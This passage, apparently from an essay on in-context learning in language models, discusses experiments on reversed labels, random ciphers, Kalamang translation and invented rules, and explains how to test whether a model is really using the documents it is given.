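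Another result is hard to reconcile with learning from labelled examples. When all the examples in the prompt had the negative label, GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mixture of labels. Such examples can't show a model where the boundary between the two classes lies. GPT-4o may have relied on the instructions, or on what it already knew about tasks such as counting zeros.

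Accuracy fell as the test items became less similar to the examples in the prompt. On average, it fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt made the models write out their reasoning as when it contained only examples, though the results varied widely. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is "a form of learning, albeit not a robust one", and that models pick up statistical features of the prompt instead of the relations that define a task.

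The experiments clearly show that performance is uneven, but they are weaker evidence for de Wynter's explanation, because accuracy alone doesn't reveal which features a model used. The figures also describe an earlier generation of models, since de Wynter left out models trained to reason before they answer. De Wynter expected those models to do better but still to struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar distributions.

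### In-context learning as a spectrum

Lampinen and colleagues see in-context learning as a spectrum. It includes every case in which training on many sequences has taught a model to use the earlier parts of a sequence to predict the later ones. A simple case is predicting a plural verb after "chases" in "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", where the subject is "boys". Other cases include working out what a pronoun refers to or which meaning of "bank" a text uses, and learning from demonstrations, instructions and explanations.

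They acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term empty. They reply with the example of a truly novel definition, a case they consider very close to that of a model keeping track of new characters in a story.

Under this definition, calling something in-context learning doesn't refute the view that prompting brings out what is already latent in the model. For example, a model can make a verb agree with its subject by applying a rule of English that it learned in training. The account is more useful for comparing how flexible different cases of in-context learning are. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish between learning new content, learning it from different kinds of presentation, and applying it in new ways. A model might learn a function from examples with whole numbers, then apply it to fractions, letters or subway stops, or write it as computer code. They found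 that a model could do some of this in simple cases.

Success of this kind would be better evidence that a model has learned a rule than success on more questions in the original format. The model would still be drawing on a latent procedure, but one less tied to a particular type of prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that different kinds of learning can interfere with each other. This might explain why some models ignore reversed labels, since the label words' usual associations compete with the new rule.

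### What came from the prompt and what came from the weights

The table compares four kinds of experiment. In the cipher experiment in the second row, the prompt contains enciphered text next to the original.

| Case | Supplied by the prompt | Supplied by the weights | Was the information new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed label | Which label goes with which class | The ability to tell the classes apart | Yes, if a coin toss decided the labels |
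| Random cipher | The entries of the key | A procedure for matching and looking up symbols | Yes |
| Kalamang | Words, endings and translated sentences | English, common sense, some Indonesian and knowledge of other languages | Very probably, but each new model needs a new check |
| Invented rules | The rules, terms and facts of the invented system | Reasoning, and knowledge of similar real systems | Probably, depending on the material |

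The evidence that the information was new is strongest for the reversed label and the random cipher, but those tasks have a very simple structure. Kalamang and invented legal systems require a model to combine many rules, but it is harder to prove that they were absent from the training data. Marmonier and colleagues' languages based on mirrored French come closest to being both clearly new and complex, because each has a random key and a different word order from French.

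The second and third columns also show why both sides can cite the same experiment. Someone asking whether Gemini already knew the Kalamang word for "village" will look at what the prompt contributed, while someone asking why Gemini could use that word in an English sentence will look at the weights.

### Judging a model that has been given documents

Gemini translated Kalamang far better with the reference material than without it. If prompting could only draw out what a model had learned in training, the two scores would have been roughly the same. So when a model is meant to work from a contract, a product manual or a set of research notes, a low score without the documents is weak evidence that it will fail with them.

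The same applies if a developer removes a subject from the training data. The model may lack the information but still have a procedure for using it, and a user could supply that information in a prompt. Finding out what the model can do with it requires testing the model with that information.

A model can fail even when it has the right documents, as the low scores on CL-bench showed. A model that answers questions about ordinary contracts well may have trouble with a contract whose rules interact unusually.

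Documents that give familiar words a new meaning need particular care. If a contract defines a "week" as five working days, the model's usual understanding of the word competes with the definition, much as happens with reversed labels. The model could interpret every other clause correctly and still calculate a deadline using seven-day weeks.

A tester can check whether the model is using the document by replacing its notice periods, part numbers or definitions with random new ones and asking the same questions again. If the answers consistently change to match, the model must be getting that information from the document. The questions should resemble the work the model will do, because finding a changed number is much easier than working out how five clauses apply to a particular case.
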